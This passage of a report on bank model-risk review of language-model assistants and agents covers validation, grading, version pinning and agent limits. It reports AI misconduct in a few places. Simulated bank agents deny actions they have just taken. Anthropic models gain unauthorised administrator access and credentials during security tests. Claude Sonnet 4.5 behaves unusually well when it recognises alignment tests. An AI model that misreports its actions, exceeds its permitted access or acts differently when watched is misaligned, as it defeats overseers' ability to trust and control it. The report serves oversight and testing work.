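When a limit is set matters as much as the seniority of the person who sets it. If the product team proposes an error limit of 2% after seeing a rate of 1.8%, the limit only describes the result. The lender should set the limit before anyone runs the final test, and record who chose it and why. The team may later have good reasons to change the limit, but the record will let the reviewer see that it changed.

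### Limits on use and triggers for a new review

A model that misses a pass mark may still be suitable for some of its intended uses. When validators find significant deficiencies, the PRA expects banks to consider allowing the model only under strict controls, or forbidding it for particular purposes. Restricting the loan system to the old regions, for example, works better if the software rejects applications from elsewhere than if the restriction appears only in a memo to sales staff.

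OSFI is more permissive in one respect. A firm may approve a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them, or if the people involved with the model give a justification for using it. A justification alone doesn't reduce the risk from those weaknesses, so a cautious second line would ask for the safeguards as well.

Approval also needs to lapse when the facts behind it change. OSFI lists events that should prompt a review:

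- a change to the model, including to its algorithms, parameters or supporting components
- a breach of its performance limits
- a significant change in its data
- the arrival of a scheduled review date

This list often applies to language models. A model's answers can change when the supplier releases a new version or when the lender's staff rewrite the instructions that the assistant receives with every complaint, even though the rewrite may look like an edit to a text file. The PRA also expects banks to test whether small updates in models that adjust themselves have added up to a material change over time.

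Firms asked OSFI for a grace period to validate suppliers' updates after deploying them, because they may have little control over when updates arrive. OSFI did not include one, but said firms could have an exceptions policy that allows limited and specific uses.

### Exceptions for urgent need

Some launches cannot wait for a full review. If criminals find a new way to impersonate the lender's customers on a Saturday, an imperfect detection model that evening may be better than a validated one in six weeks. The Federal Reserve's exception for urgent business needs could cover that launch if the lender tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and adds controls such as closer monitoring.

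Those conditions make a single early launch safer, but a bank could still launch early every month because the 2026 guidance does not define urgency.

The PRA expects banks to decide in advance which exceptions they would allow for material models. An exception that lets a bank use a model without approval or validation should be temporary, and senior management should know about it and support it. The bank should also adjust the output to allow for the model's weaknesses. The board's limits on model risk should include measures for exceptions, which gives directors a reason to ask how many there are.

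The lender could build on this by defining urgency as harm that will grow while deployment is delayed, so that a missed sales target would not qualify. Someone outside the product team would approve each exception, and the approval would expire after, say, 30 days. If the team had not completed validation by then, the lender would switch the model off unless a more senior person extended the approval in writing.

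The second line should also count exceptions by team and report the totals to the board. One exception in a year may reflect an emergency, but six from the same team suggest that the team plans launches without leaving time for review, or that the second line has too few reviewers. The lender would need to find out which, because refusing more exceptions would not fix a shortage of reviewers.

### When the standard is the fault

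Meeting a standard helps only if the standard is sound. Meta wrote detailed rules for its chatbots and several departments approved them, but the rules still permitted behaviour that the company later said it should never have allowed.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined the chatbot behaviour that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

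The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception for statements demeaning people because of characteristics such as race. One example of an acceptable response was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Chatbots could also make false claims about living people if they added a disclaimer.

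Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently and said it had not revised other passages Reuters had raised. Meta declined to share the updated document.

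The rules were specific and easy to apply because they gave sample answers marked acceptable or unacceptable. The problem was that a reviewer applying them correctly could have passed a chatbot's romantic conversation with a child. A very low failure rate would only have shown that the chatbot followed the rules.

Some Meta safety staff had warned much earlier that AI companions were capable of sexual interactions, according to internal documents from a New Mexico court case described in Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). In January 2024 the head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic AI characters under 18 for adults to use, according to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026). The state alleges that Meta's leaders rejected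 their safety staff's recommendations. Meta calls this a selective reading and says the documents show that Mark Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots from younger users. The emails concern the companion products, so they do not show whether Sinha or his colleagues had objected to the written rules.

Meta later gave its contractors stricter rules that bar romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. In January 2026 the company suspended teenagers' access to AI companions until it had built a new version.

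A second line can guard against this by reviewing its standards as critically as it reviews models. The PRA expects boards to approve firm-wide model risk policies and review them regularly, and internal auditors to check that those policies meet its expectations. Meta has said that the passages about children in its document conflicted with its other policies. For a document like that, a more practical check would be to ask people who did not write it, including child-safety specialists, which of the permitted examples conflict with the company's other policies.

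## How does it review a model before deployment?

A reviewer finds out exactly what would be deployed, reads the developers' evidence, examines the design and the data, runs new tests, records the defects and recommends a decision. Banks developed this sequence for statistical models and are adapting it to language models. Under SR 26-2, US banks have no model guidance for doing this. *Risk.net* reports in *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* that Bank of America and Goldman Sachs were already validating generative AI models by default before the old guidance ended.

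The head of model risk will decide whether the lender can launch its complaints assistant, the medium-tier system that drafts replies for staff to check and send. Suppose the lender applies its limit of fewer than 1 error in 100 replies separately to the 500 complaints a year from businesses close to insolvency.

### Agreeing what is under review

The reviewer first asks the product team what will go live. The answer should cover the version of the language model, the instructions it receives with each complaint, the documents it can look up, the software that connects these parts and the staff who check the drafts. "The same model as the staff search tool, which you already approved" is a weak answer because the other parts of the system can change the results a lot.

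In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026), who works at a Turkish bank, tested how a model's set-up affects its performance in a simulated retail bank. He ran four openly available models through the same 156 customer cases in five set-ups. In one, the model could reach the bank's manual only through a search tool. A case counted as correct if the model broke no conduct rules and did everything it should have done. One model got 93.6% of cases right in its best set-up and 82.1% in its worst, while another varied by only 1.9 points. The test for whether models differ in this way narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so the evidence for that difference is only suggestive.

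A model's instructions can also affect its performance, so the reviewer asks the team to freeze them during the review and repeats the affected tests if anyone changes them. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 simulated complaints from real ones about airlines, hotels, shops and other services. In one experiment, giving GPT-5 a written procedure raised its average score from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5, but adding guidance based on past cases to that procedure lowered it to 3.58.

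### Reading the developers' evidence

The team reports that it tested the assistant on 300 of last year's complaints and found no errors. The reviewer asks who chose the complaints, who decided what a correct reply was, which version produced the replies and how many times the team ran the test. The reviewer can't learn any of this from a slide marked "100% accurate". The Federal Reserve advises banks to judge the quality and extent of developers' evidence, and the reviewer needs the individual replies to do that.

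The reviewer also asks for a log of every run. It lists five, with changes to the instructions between them, and only the last had no errors. Improving a system until it works isn't dishonest, but it makes the clean result weaker evidence than it first appeared. Most of the errors in the first four runs were wrong appeal deadlines, so the reviewer knows to check those first.

### Checking the design and the data

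Conceptual soundness means that a model's design makes sense for its job. The Federal Reserve includes the main modelling choices, the assumptions, the judgements behind them and the selection of data. For a loan formula, a reviewer can ask why each factor should predict repayment. Nobody can do this for each of a language model's billions of parameters, but the reviewer can still examine how the lender has used the model.

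Reviewers can test directly whether a model is robust and fair, according to Greg Kirczenow, who led AI model risk at the Canadian bank RBC. In an interview with RBC Borealis, the bank's AI research arm, he argued that being able to explain a model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for showing that it has these qualities.

For the complaints assistant, the reviewer asks the team why this design should produce correct appeal deadlines. A good score on a public finance benchmark is a weak answer, as *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) explains. A benchmark tests a model on fixed questions, but the bank's own system can still retrieve the wrong document or leave out a condition. The paper comes from Prometeia, a consultancy that works for banks, and argues from experience rather than an experiment.

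A better answer traces each deadline to its source. In this system, the language model reads the policy and the case file and calculates the date itself, which should worry the reviewer. In Huyut's simulation, the models handled the 14-day window for withdrawing from a credit agreement correctly in only 67% to 71% of cases, whatever the set-up. Those models were medium-sized and had step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the lender's model may be much better at dates. But ordinary software can calculate a date exactly, and the team has given no reason to use a language model for it.

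The reviewer also asks whether the assistant receives all the information it needs. Ng and colleagues found that models often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and did much better when given the customer's full account from the start. If the lender's assistant gets only the latest email in a long dispute, better instructions won't supply the missing facts.

Data checks cover the documents the assistant looks up and the complaints the team used for testing. Reviewers check whether the policies are current and whether the files contain personal details that could appear in someone else's letter. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, by Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2025), lists such checks. It calls for test samples large and varied enough to represent the people the system will serve. Where a bank has no ready categories,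 it suggests using software to group texts by meaning, so that reviewers can draw cases from every group.

The answers used to score the assistant also need checking. The lender's team treated the replies staff had sent as correct, but staff make mistakes, and an assistant that repeated those mistakes would get full marks. The reviewer asks two experienced complaints handlers to each work out the correct deadline, amount and right of appeal independently, then settle their disagreements before they see the assistant's drafts.

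### Rereading old tests and running new ones

A reviewer who reads through the developers' tests can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the results, a miscounted total or a missing group of customers. This takes a day or two and is often enough for a low-risk tool. Rerunning the tests also checks that the reported results are real. Either way, the reviewer depends on the developers' choice of test cases and their idea of what could go wrong.

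In new tests, someone outside the team chooses complaints that the developers have not seen and judges the assistant's replies. These tests can show that the assistant works only on complaints like those its developers had in mind. Kirczenow makes a similar point about holdout data, the cases that developers set aside for testing. A good result on holdout data shows that a model works on similar data, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will perform later. PwC describes an independent review of every component of a model, with detailed independent testing for material models.

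Reviewers of statistical models rely heavily on outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For the loan system, the lender can wait to see who repays. Most letters cannot be checked this way, because a customer who receives the wrong deadline may give up, so the reviewer needed the handlers to write the correct answers in advance.

The reviewer draws 500 fresh routine complaints and 300 from businesses close to insolvency. The assistant makes one error in the routine group and 24 (8%) in the near-insolvency group. The team's own sample of 300 had included only about 15 from such businesses.

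Staff are part of the system too, so the reviewer tests them by adding 20 drafts with deliberate errors to a normal day's work, and they catch 11. Few banks seem to run tests like this. *Risk.net*'s 2026 study of 44 banks, summarised with *Banks are automating GenAI testing, but scope varies widely*, found that few formally evaluate the human checks on their generative AI. A third keep no logs for these models.

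### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the team's 300 clean cases had all come from a single honest run. If the assistant fails on a fraction *p* of complaints, the chance that *n* independent cases all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 cases:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the shortcut 3/*n* works for any reasonably large test with no failures. The result means that an assistant with a failure rate above 1% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures, not that 1% of replies are wrong.

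A 1% failure rate allows up to 500 failures a month at a large bank with 50,000 monthly conversations, and up to 100 a year at the lender, which receives 10,000 complaints a year. If a firm can tolerate only 1 failure in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 cases without a failure, which is three years of the lender's complaints.

The test also needs more cases if any case fails. This table gives the number of cases needed to keep the 95% upper bound within each limit.

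| Highest failure rate allowed | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) reports the same pattern for a looser standard. To show a failure rate under 5% with 90% confidence, a tester needs 45 cases if none fail, 77 if one fails, or 105 if two fail.

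Small tests also often reject good systems. An assistant that fails on 0.5% of complaints is well within the lender's limit, but it has a 78% chance of at least one failure in 299 cases. A test of 913 cases that allows four failures gives the same protection against a bad assistant and would pass this one about half the time. The reviewer had decided beforehand to allow one error in the 500 routine complaints, so the assistant passed that part.

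All of this arithmetic rests on assumptions, and each can fail in an ordinary review:

- **The cases are independent.** If the team took 30 complaints and reworded each one ten times, the 300 results may tell the reviewer little more than 30 would. The upper bound is then closer to 10%.
- **The cases represent real use.** A clean result on 15 businesses close to insolvency rules out only failure rates above 18% for that group.
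- **The grader catches every failure.** If it catches 80%, a clean run of 300 gives an upper bound of 1.25%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before relying on a count of zero.
- **The system stays the same.** A supplier's update after the test can make the result out of date.
- **The team reports every run.** An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300. If the team makes five runs on fresh cases and reports the best, the chance rises to 22%.

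Another problem was that the lender's team reused the same 300 complaints while changing the instructions between runs. By the fifth run, it had fitted the instructions to those particular complaints.

Random testing is of little use for measuring very rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a run of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public safety benchmark, in which the system causes no harm. This result is 0.77 times as likely if the system causes harm once in 1,000 prompts as it is if the rate is once in 2,000, so it barely helps a reviewer tell the two rates apart.

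Kaur proposes tests that separate safe systems from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. By Kaur's calculation, one failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no failures. These rates are illustrative, and a reviewer would rarely know the real ones. But the example supports spending part of the budget on complaints chosen because they are likely to break the assistant, and reporting those results separately from the random sample.

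### Grading replies with another model

The reviewer's tests will produce about 1,400 replies, including replies to the reworded complaints described below. At five minutes each, one person would need about three weeks to read them. Many firms therefore use a second language model to assess the replies. It receives the complaint, the policy, the reply and a list of criteria, and returns a pass or fail for each criterion.

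Payzun and colleagues list nineteen known faults in such graders, including a bias toward long or confident answers and toward text from the grader's own family of models. They recommend criteria with worked examples, a fixed version of the grader, several different graders, and human review when the graders disagree. They also want reports to show the worst cases as well as averages.

A grader can also make the same mistakes as the model it tests. In one of Huyut's set-ups, a second copy of the same model checked every action and message before it went out. Rule violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases, with no rise in wrongful refusals. But accuracy on the 14-day withdrawal window stayed at 66.7%, probably because the second copy miscounted the days in the same way. The lender's reviewer should use a different model as the grader, and check dates and amounts with ordinary code.

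Reviewing only the conversation is risky if a system can take actions. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of violations the model told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. The complaints assistant only drafts letters, so its reviewer can judge it from the text alone.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, checked its model graders against a human. Two models graded the same 3,000 answers and agreed on 91.6% of them. One of the study's authors then labelled all 252 answers on which they disagreed and another 252 on which they agreed, without seeing either model's verdict. After weighting, the main grader matched the human on 91.4% of answers and the second on 90.0%. When they differed from the human, the main grader tended to be too strict and the second too lenient. The researchers kept the main grader,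 and the stricter grader is also the right choice for a safety review.

Other checks rely on much less evidence. *EADC* (2026), a test of how well models answer compliance questions, compared its grader with a human expert on 36 responses. It found a strong correlation between their scores (0.82) and concluded that the grader was reliable. But even if the two had agreed on all 36 responses, they could still disagree on up to 8% of the rest, which is far too many for a system with a 1% error limit.

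Human graders also make mistakes. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a model grader with human annotators on 522 customer-support cases, using an expert auditor's labels as the correct answers. The model beat the annotators on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster. For routine judgements with clear yes-or-no criteria, a good model grader may well be better than tired staff.

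Overall agreement can mislead when failures are rare. If 1% of replies contain an error, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect human 99% of the time and catches nothing. The reviewer should put known errors into correct replies and count how many the grader finds.

Even a test with planted errors can overstate how reliable a grader is, so the errors need to include subtle ones. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used two models to check whether reworded complaints had kept their facts. The models flagged 99% and 98% of deliberate changes to the facts as material. On ordinary rewordings, one flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7%, and they agreed little more than chance would predict.

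Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, proposed a more formal way to combine machine scores with human judgement. People label a sample of replies as pass or fail, and a statistical model uses those labels to estimate how likely a person is to pass a reply with a given machine score. A second labelled sample shows how uncertain those estimates are. The machine's verdict is accepted when a reply's score clearly indicates a pass or a fail, and a person reviews the other replies. The lender's reviewer could use this method for the routine complaints and have people read all 300 replies to businesses close to insolvency.

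### Comparing the assistant with something simpler

The reviewer next asks what the language model adds over a simpler system, such as ordinary software that fills in the dates and amounts in standard letters. The lender's standard requires this comparison only for high-tier systems, but here it takes little work, and the wrong deadlines are a reason to make it.

A team that compares its system with an older language model may show that it chose the better model, but not that the lender needs a language model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give the example of summaries, where a bank could compare newly written text with the output of a simpler method that only copies sentences from the source. The comparison is useful only if the bank would consider using the simpler method.

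Suppose the standard letters get every deadline right, but staff have to rewrite 60% of them because they don't address the complaint. Staff rewrite only 20% of the assistant's drafts. The lender could combine the two systems by having the language model write the explanation and having software fill in a standard paragraph on the deadline and the right of appeal.

### Testing wording and fairness

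Two businesses with the same complaint should get the same answer, even if one owner writes formally and the other makes spelling mistakes. The team can't rule out unequal treatment just by saying that the assistant never sees a customer's age or education, because people's writing often reflects both.

Priest tested this on real complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Two language models were told to rewrite each complaint in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles varied by the writer's apparent age, education, social status and type of area. Three AI systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. The systems were two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each remedy. The main test covered 1,000 complaints, and Priest fixed the hypotheses before running it.

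Complaints written in a style that suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status person received slightly more generous remedies, but groups differed by no more than half a percentage point in how often they received money. Individual results varied much more. When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint, the decision about money differed 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. A lender that checked only group averages would have missed most of these differences, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

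Some rewritten complaints changed a fact. But in a smaller sample, after Priest removed those that either checker had flagged, GPT-4o-mini still gave inconsistent answers at 94% of the earlier rate. The systems' instructions also included how often each remedy had been given in the past, so other instructions might produce different figures.

Priest's design includes two controls that a reviewer should copy. The first is to submit the same text twice. Jev's preferred remedy changed in 2.5% of these repeats, so some of the variation had nothing to do with style. The second is to change a fact that ought to matter, such as adding a documented bank error. Without this control, an assistant that offered nobody a refund would pass the wording test. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to changes in the facts than to changes in style.

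Repeated runs also help the reviewer check whether the assistant handles a particular complaint reliably. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each test prompt 20 times on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to see whether it would refuse. A single run matched the majority result 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. For estimating the assistant's overall failure rate, new complaints are more useful than repeats of old ones.

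*Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, a paper in the Journal of Risk Model Validation, applies similar measures to a sanctions-screening system. It examines how much the system's answers change with the prompt, how stable they are and how well they match human judgement.

At the lender, the reviewer rewrites 200 complaints in three styles. For nine complaints, the assistant offers a refund in response to one version but not another. When the reviewer submits identical text twice, the refund decision changes in two cases, so chance explains some of the differences between versions but probably not all of them.

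### Writing and grading the findings

A useful finding states what went wrong, how often, for whom, against which limit and with what consequence. "The assistant struggles with complex complaints" is a poor finding because nobody could tell when the team had fixed the problem. SR 26-2 contains no scale for grading findings, so each bank needs its own. At the lender, the team must fix a high-severity finding before using the system for the customers affected. If the finding is medium-severity, the team can launch with safeguards and a deadline for the fix. A low-severity finding can wait until the next scheduled review.

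| Finding | Severity | Team's proposed fix | Proof the reviewer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadlines in 24 of 300 replies to businesses close to insolvency | High | Calculate dates with ordinary software | Tests of every date rule, then a pass on fresh complaints |
| Staff missed 9 of 20 planted errors | Medium | Show the source of each date and amount beside the draft | A repeat with new planted errors |
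| Refund offers changed with wording in 9 of 200 complaints | Medium | Rewrite each complaint in a standard style first | The same wording test, including both controls |
| Test records omit the version of the instructions | Low | Add the version to the records | The completed records |

Severity should depend on the harm to customers, not on how hard the defect is to fix. The incorrect deadlines are high severity because a business that relies on one may lose its right to appeal, and these businesses are the least able to absorb that loss.

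### The first line's response and the decision

The team can agree to fix a finding, dispute it, or ask someone with the authority to accept the risk. Disputes are useful when they come with evidence. The reviewer first counted 26 wrong deadlines, but the team showed that two were correct under a policy that changed in the autumn. This reduced the count to 24 but did not change the severity.

Staff missed 9 of the 20 planted errors, which weakens the team's further argument that the wrong deadlines matter less because staff read every draft. At that rate, about 3.6% of letters to these businesses, or roughly 18 a year, would still go out with a wrong deadline. Twenty errors give only a rough estimate, but staff would have to catch nearly nine errors in ten to bring that share below 1%.

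The reviewer accepts the proposal to rewrite complaints in a standard style only as something to test, because it may not fix the lender's problem. The lender's finding is about individual complaints, and when Priest tried something very similar, decisions about individual complaints did not become detectably more stable. The rewriting cut GPT-4o-mini's gap between education levels by 94% and its gap between social classes by 87%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps, so that Jev then favoured the opposite groups.

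The head of model risk can now approve the assistant fully, reject it, or approve it with conditions. Under full approval, businesses close to insolvency would receive letters with wrong deadlines. Rejection would be right if the lender could not separate those customers from the rest, or if the routine replies had also failed. The lender can separate them and the routine replies passed, so the head of model risk gives conditional approval. The assistant may draft replies to routine complaints, while software sends complaints from businesses close to insolvency to staff, who write the replies themselves. A later section covers what happens if a senior executive overrides such a decision.

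The condition depends on the lender's software, which identifies businesses close to insolvency by a flag on their accounts. If the flag misses one in ten of these businesses, about 50 of their complaints a year will still reach the assistant. The reviewer therefore checks the flag against a sample of accounts before the launch.

### Proof that the fixes work

Two weeks later, the team reports that it has moved the date calculation into ordinary software and that all 24 failed replies now have the right deadline. This is progress, but the team knew which replies had failed when it worked on the fix, so it could have corrected each one without solving the general problem.

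Ordinary software is easier to test than a language model because the reviewer can check its rules one by one. The reviewer enters complaints that arrive on a weekend, at the end of February or on the last day of a repayment plan, and compares each date the software calculates with one worked out by hand. These tests give better evidence about the calculation than a random sample would. They don't show that the assistant puts the right date in the letter, so the reviewer still needs to test the whole system on fresh complaints.

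The lender has 185 unused complaints from businesses close to insolvency, because the reviewer used 300 of last year's 500 and the team used about 15. Even if the model made no errors on any of them, the upper bound would be 1.6%, which is still above the limit. The lender needs another 114 complaints, which will take nearly three months to arrive at about 42 a month.

In the meantime, the assistant can run in what Payzun and colleagues call shadow mode. It drafts replies to these businesses, but nobody sends them, and the reviewer compares them with the letters staff write. The reviewer also repeats the routine tests, since moving the date calculation may have broken something else, and runs some of them on the live system. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend testing there because the same model and prompt can give different results than in development. Until the reviewer has seen these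 results, the finding stays open and staff keep writing the letters to businesses close to insolvency.

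## Can it review generative models, agents and bought-in systems?

A second line can review a system built on a language model if its approval covers one use, one version and one set of permissions. It can learn much less about the underlying model, which usually belongs to a supplier. Many banks lack the staff time for these reviews, so some firms have begun to automate them.

### Approving a use instead of a model

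The lender's complaints assistant is fairly easy to review because it does only one task. Microsoft Copilot, a general assistant that banks have given to their staff, can draft an email, summarise a contract or check a spreadsheet, and no reviewer could list everything employees will ask it to do. Most banks skipped validation for Copilot by classing it as a productivity tool, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* The head of AI at a large global bank told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model", which is a general-purpose model that others build products on.

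Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense, but still wants banks to validate the generative system and each application built on it before deployment. He bases this on tests whose results he kept confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the validation found. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, which draws on a survey of European banks, also recommends approving and tiering each use separately.

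An approval should define the permitted use narrowly enough that it is possible to tell when someone has gone outside it. The lender's approval allows the assistant to draft replies to routine complaints for staff to check. The staff search tool needs a separate approval, but reviewers can do the shared work once, such as checking the supplier's security, and repeat only the tests that depend on the use.

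This works less well for a general assistant, because staff keep inventing new uses. The lender could publish a list of permitted uses, block the assistant from reading loan files and sample its logs every month. If the sample shows a loan officer asking whether a borrower looks trustworthy, the assistant is being used as a credit model that the second line hasn't reviewed. The supplier's contract is little help. An opinion piece in American Banker pointed out that such a contract may protect a bank's data without controlling how staff use the answers.

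### What a supplier won't show

A supplier may keep its training data and methods secret, which makes it hard to judge whether the model's design is sound. According to IBM's comparison of the two sets of US guidance, banks under SR 11-7 were to investigate the supplier, assess the data and assumptions behind the model, use other validation techniques where they could not see the code, and test the results on their own business. SR 26-2 gives similar guidance in less detail.

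Testing from outside answers some of the lender's questions well and others hardly at all.

| What the lender wants to know | What it can learn by testing | What the contract could require |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model handle the lender's complaints correctly? | Most of what it needs, from past cases | Little more |
| Did the test questions appear in the training data? | Something, by using complaints written after training ended | The date when the training data ends |
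| Which version answered yesterday? | Very little | A version label on every answer, and notice of changes |
| What happens to customers' data? | Almost nothing | Limits on storage and reuse, with evidence from an outside auditor |
| Does the model fail in situations nobody has tried? | Only what new tests happen to find | The supplier's own test results and prompt notice of incidents |

Suppliers often do not fully meet such requests. ProSight (2026), a financial industry association, surveyed model risk staff at banks before SR 26-2 came out. Only 2% said suppliers did very well or extremely well at describing the black-box parts of their models. Nearly half said at most a tenth of their suppliers provided evidence of independent validation. When a supplier's documents are deficient, 84% ask for more and 10% accept the supplier's word that the model is valid.

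Over three years, 96% of banks had not ended any supplier relationship because of these failings. Some suppliers may have fixed the problem when asked, but Will Kutteh, who directs ProSight's validation consortium, thinks banks are "beholden to their providers" because building their own models can cost too much.

A bank therefore has the most bargaining power before it signs. In the survey, 76% of respondents said their model risk team was closely involved in bringing on suppliers. If the supplier still refuses, the reviewer can limit what the bank uses the model for. A model whose supplier reveals little may be acceptable for drafting letters that staff check, but the reviewer should want much stronger test results before the bank uses it to decide who gets a loan.

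### When the supplier changes the model

Version pinning means setting the lender's software to use one dated version of a model until the lender chooses to switch. This gives the reviewer time to run a regression test, which compares the old and new versions' answers on the same cases to find any that have become worse.

Suppose the lender runs both versions on 500 routine complaints. The old version makes one error, and the new version makes the same error and seven more. If the versions were equally good, each reply that changed between right and wrong would be equally likely to get better or worse, so the chance that all seven got worse would be (½)⁷, or 1 in 128. The new version's error rate of 1.6% also exceeds the lender's limit of 1%, so the lender keeps the old version.

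To compare a new version of a language model with the old one, the reviewer needs to rerun the old version rather than rely on its original review results. Validators have long assumed that a model gives a stable, repeatable output for a given input, according to *Rethinking model validation for GenAI governance*. A language model may answer differently on a second run, so a difference from the original results could be chance.

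Totals can also hide changes. Suppose both versions of the loan system accept 1,200 of 2,000 past applications, but the new version rejects 45 businesses that the old one accepted and accepts 45 that the old one rejected. A report that compared only acceptance rates would show no change.

Pinning a model version works only until the supplier retires it. If the lender's review takes six weeks and the supplier gives 30 days' notice, the lender must either switch the assistant off or run a version it hasn't finished testing. The contract should therefore set a notice period longer than the review. Other parts of the system can also change while the model is pinned, such as the documents it looks up or the supplier's filters. When a new version arrives, old test cases may not reveal its new abilities. If it can now follow links in customers' emails, for example, the lender needs new tests for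 that.

The lender may not be able to keep a fixed version of a feature inside bought-in office software. It could ask the feature the same 100 questions every night and investigate when the answers change. McKinsey now counts monitoring after launch as a main part of validation, since a single review cannot cover a system that keeps changing.

### Agents need limits as well as tests

Only 11% of ProSight's respondents said their banks were using agents, which means many second lines have little experience of reviewing agents. Suppose the lender's product team wants the complaints assistant to look up the account, decide on a refund, pay it and send the letter without waiting for staff.

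Reading the final letter is no longer enough, because the agent can do damage before writing it. Small error rates also add up over many steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance of completing a 20-step task without error is only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An agent that detects and corrects its mistakes will complete more tasks correctly, so the reviewer has to test whole tasks. The reviewer also compares the agent's account of its work with the log, since the models in Huyut's simulated bank sometimes denied actions they had just taken.

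Limits on what the agent can do give firmer protection than tests of what it tends to do. The reviewer and the product team might agree on these:

| Action | Limit that ordinary software enforces | When the agent must stop and hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | The complaining customer's file only | It tries to open another file |
| Pay refunds | $100 per customer and $2,000 a day in total | It reaches either limit |
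| Send letters | Deadlines and appeal rights come from standard text | The customer mentions insolvency or legal action |
| Change account details | Blocked | It makes any attempt |

With these limits, the agent could wrongly pay out at most $6,000 over a three-day weekend, however badly the model behaved. No test on sample complaints could give such a firm guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the agent can't change the limits or reach the payment system another way, so the reviewer tries to get the agent to do both.

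The reviewer also triggers each stopping rule on purpose, because stopping the agent can cause harm too. If the agent sends a letter promising a refund and then reaches the daily limit before paying, the customer doesn't get the promised money. Someone on the complaints staff must receive the unfinished case and be able to see which steps the agent completed.

In the October 2026 prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried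 to evade oversight. Without effective limits, then, an agent can cross a boundary while doing its assigned task, so a reviewer should test agents on copies of the lender's systems, without live passwords.

Banks rely mostly on people to catch AI's mistakes. In ProSight's survey, 71% used human review to control AI, while 22% tested whether outputs were reasonable, 10% measured how often the AI made things up and 6% tested for bias. Human review doesn't scale well to agents. If an agent took 30 actions on each of the lender's 10,000 yearly complaints, staff would have to give 300,000 approvals a year. Those staff missed 9 of 20 planted errors when they had only letters to read. Anthropic warned investors that autonomous work could move too fast for human reviewers to monitor.

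*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. The lender could reserve human approval for large refunds and other actions that are hard to undo, and rely on software limits for the rest.

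### When a model recognises the test

Every test relies on the system behaving the same way after launch. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, recognised many of the company's alignment tests and, in Anthropic's words, "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation" (quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*).

Fortune (2025) reported that a model showed signs of recognising it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment. If the 13% were spread evenly and the model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, a true failure rate of 1% would be measured as 0.87%, which is a small error. But recognition was more common in strange scenarios, which testers often need to provoke rare and dangerous behaviour, so the results could be least reliable for that behaviour.

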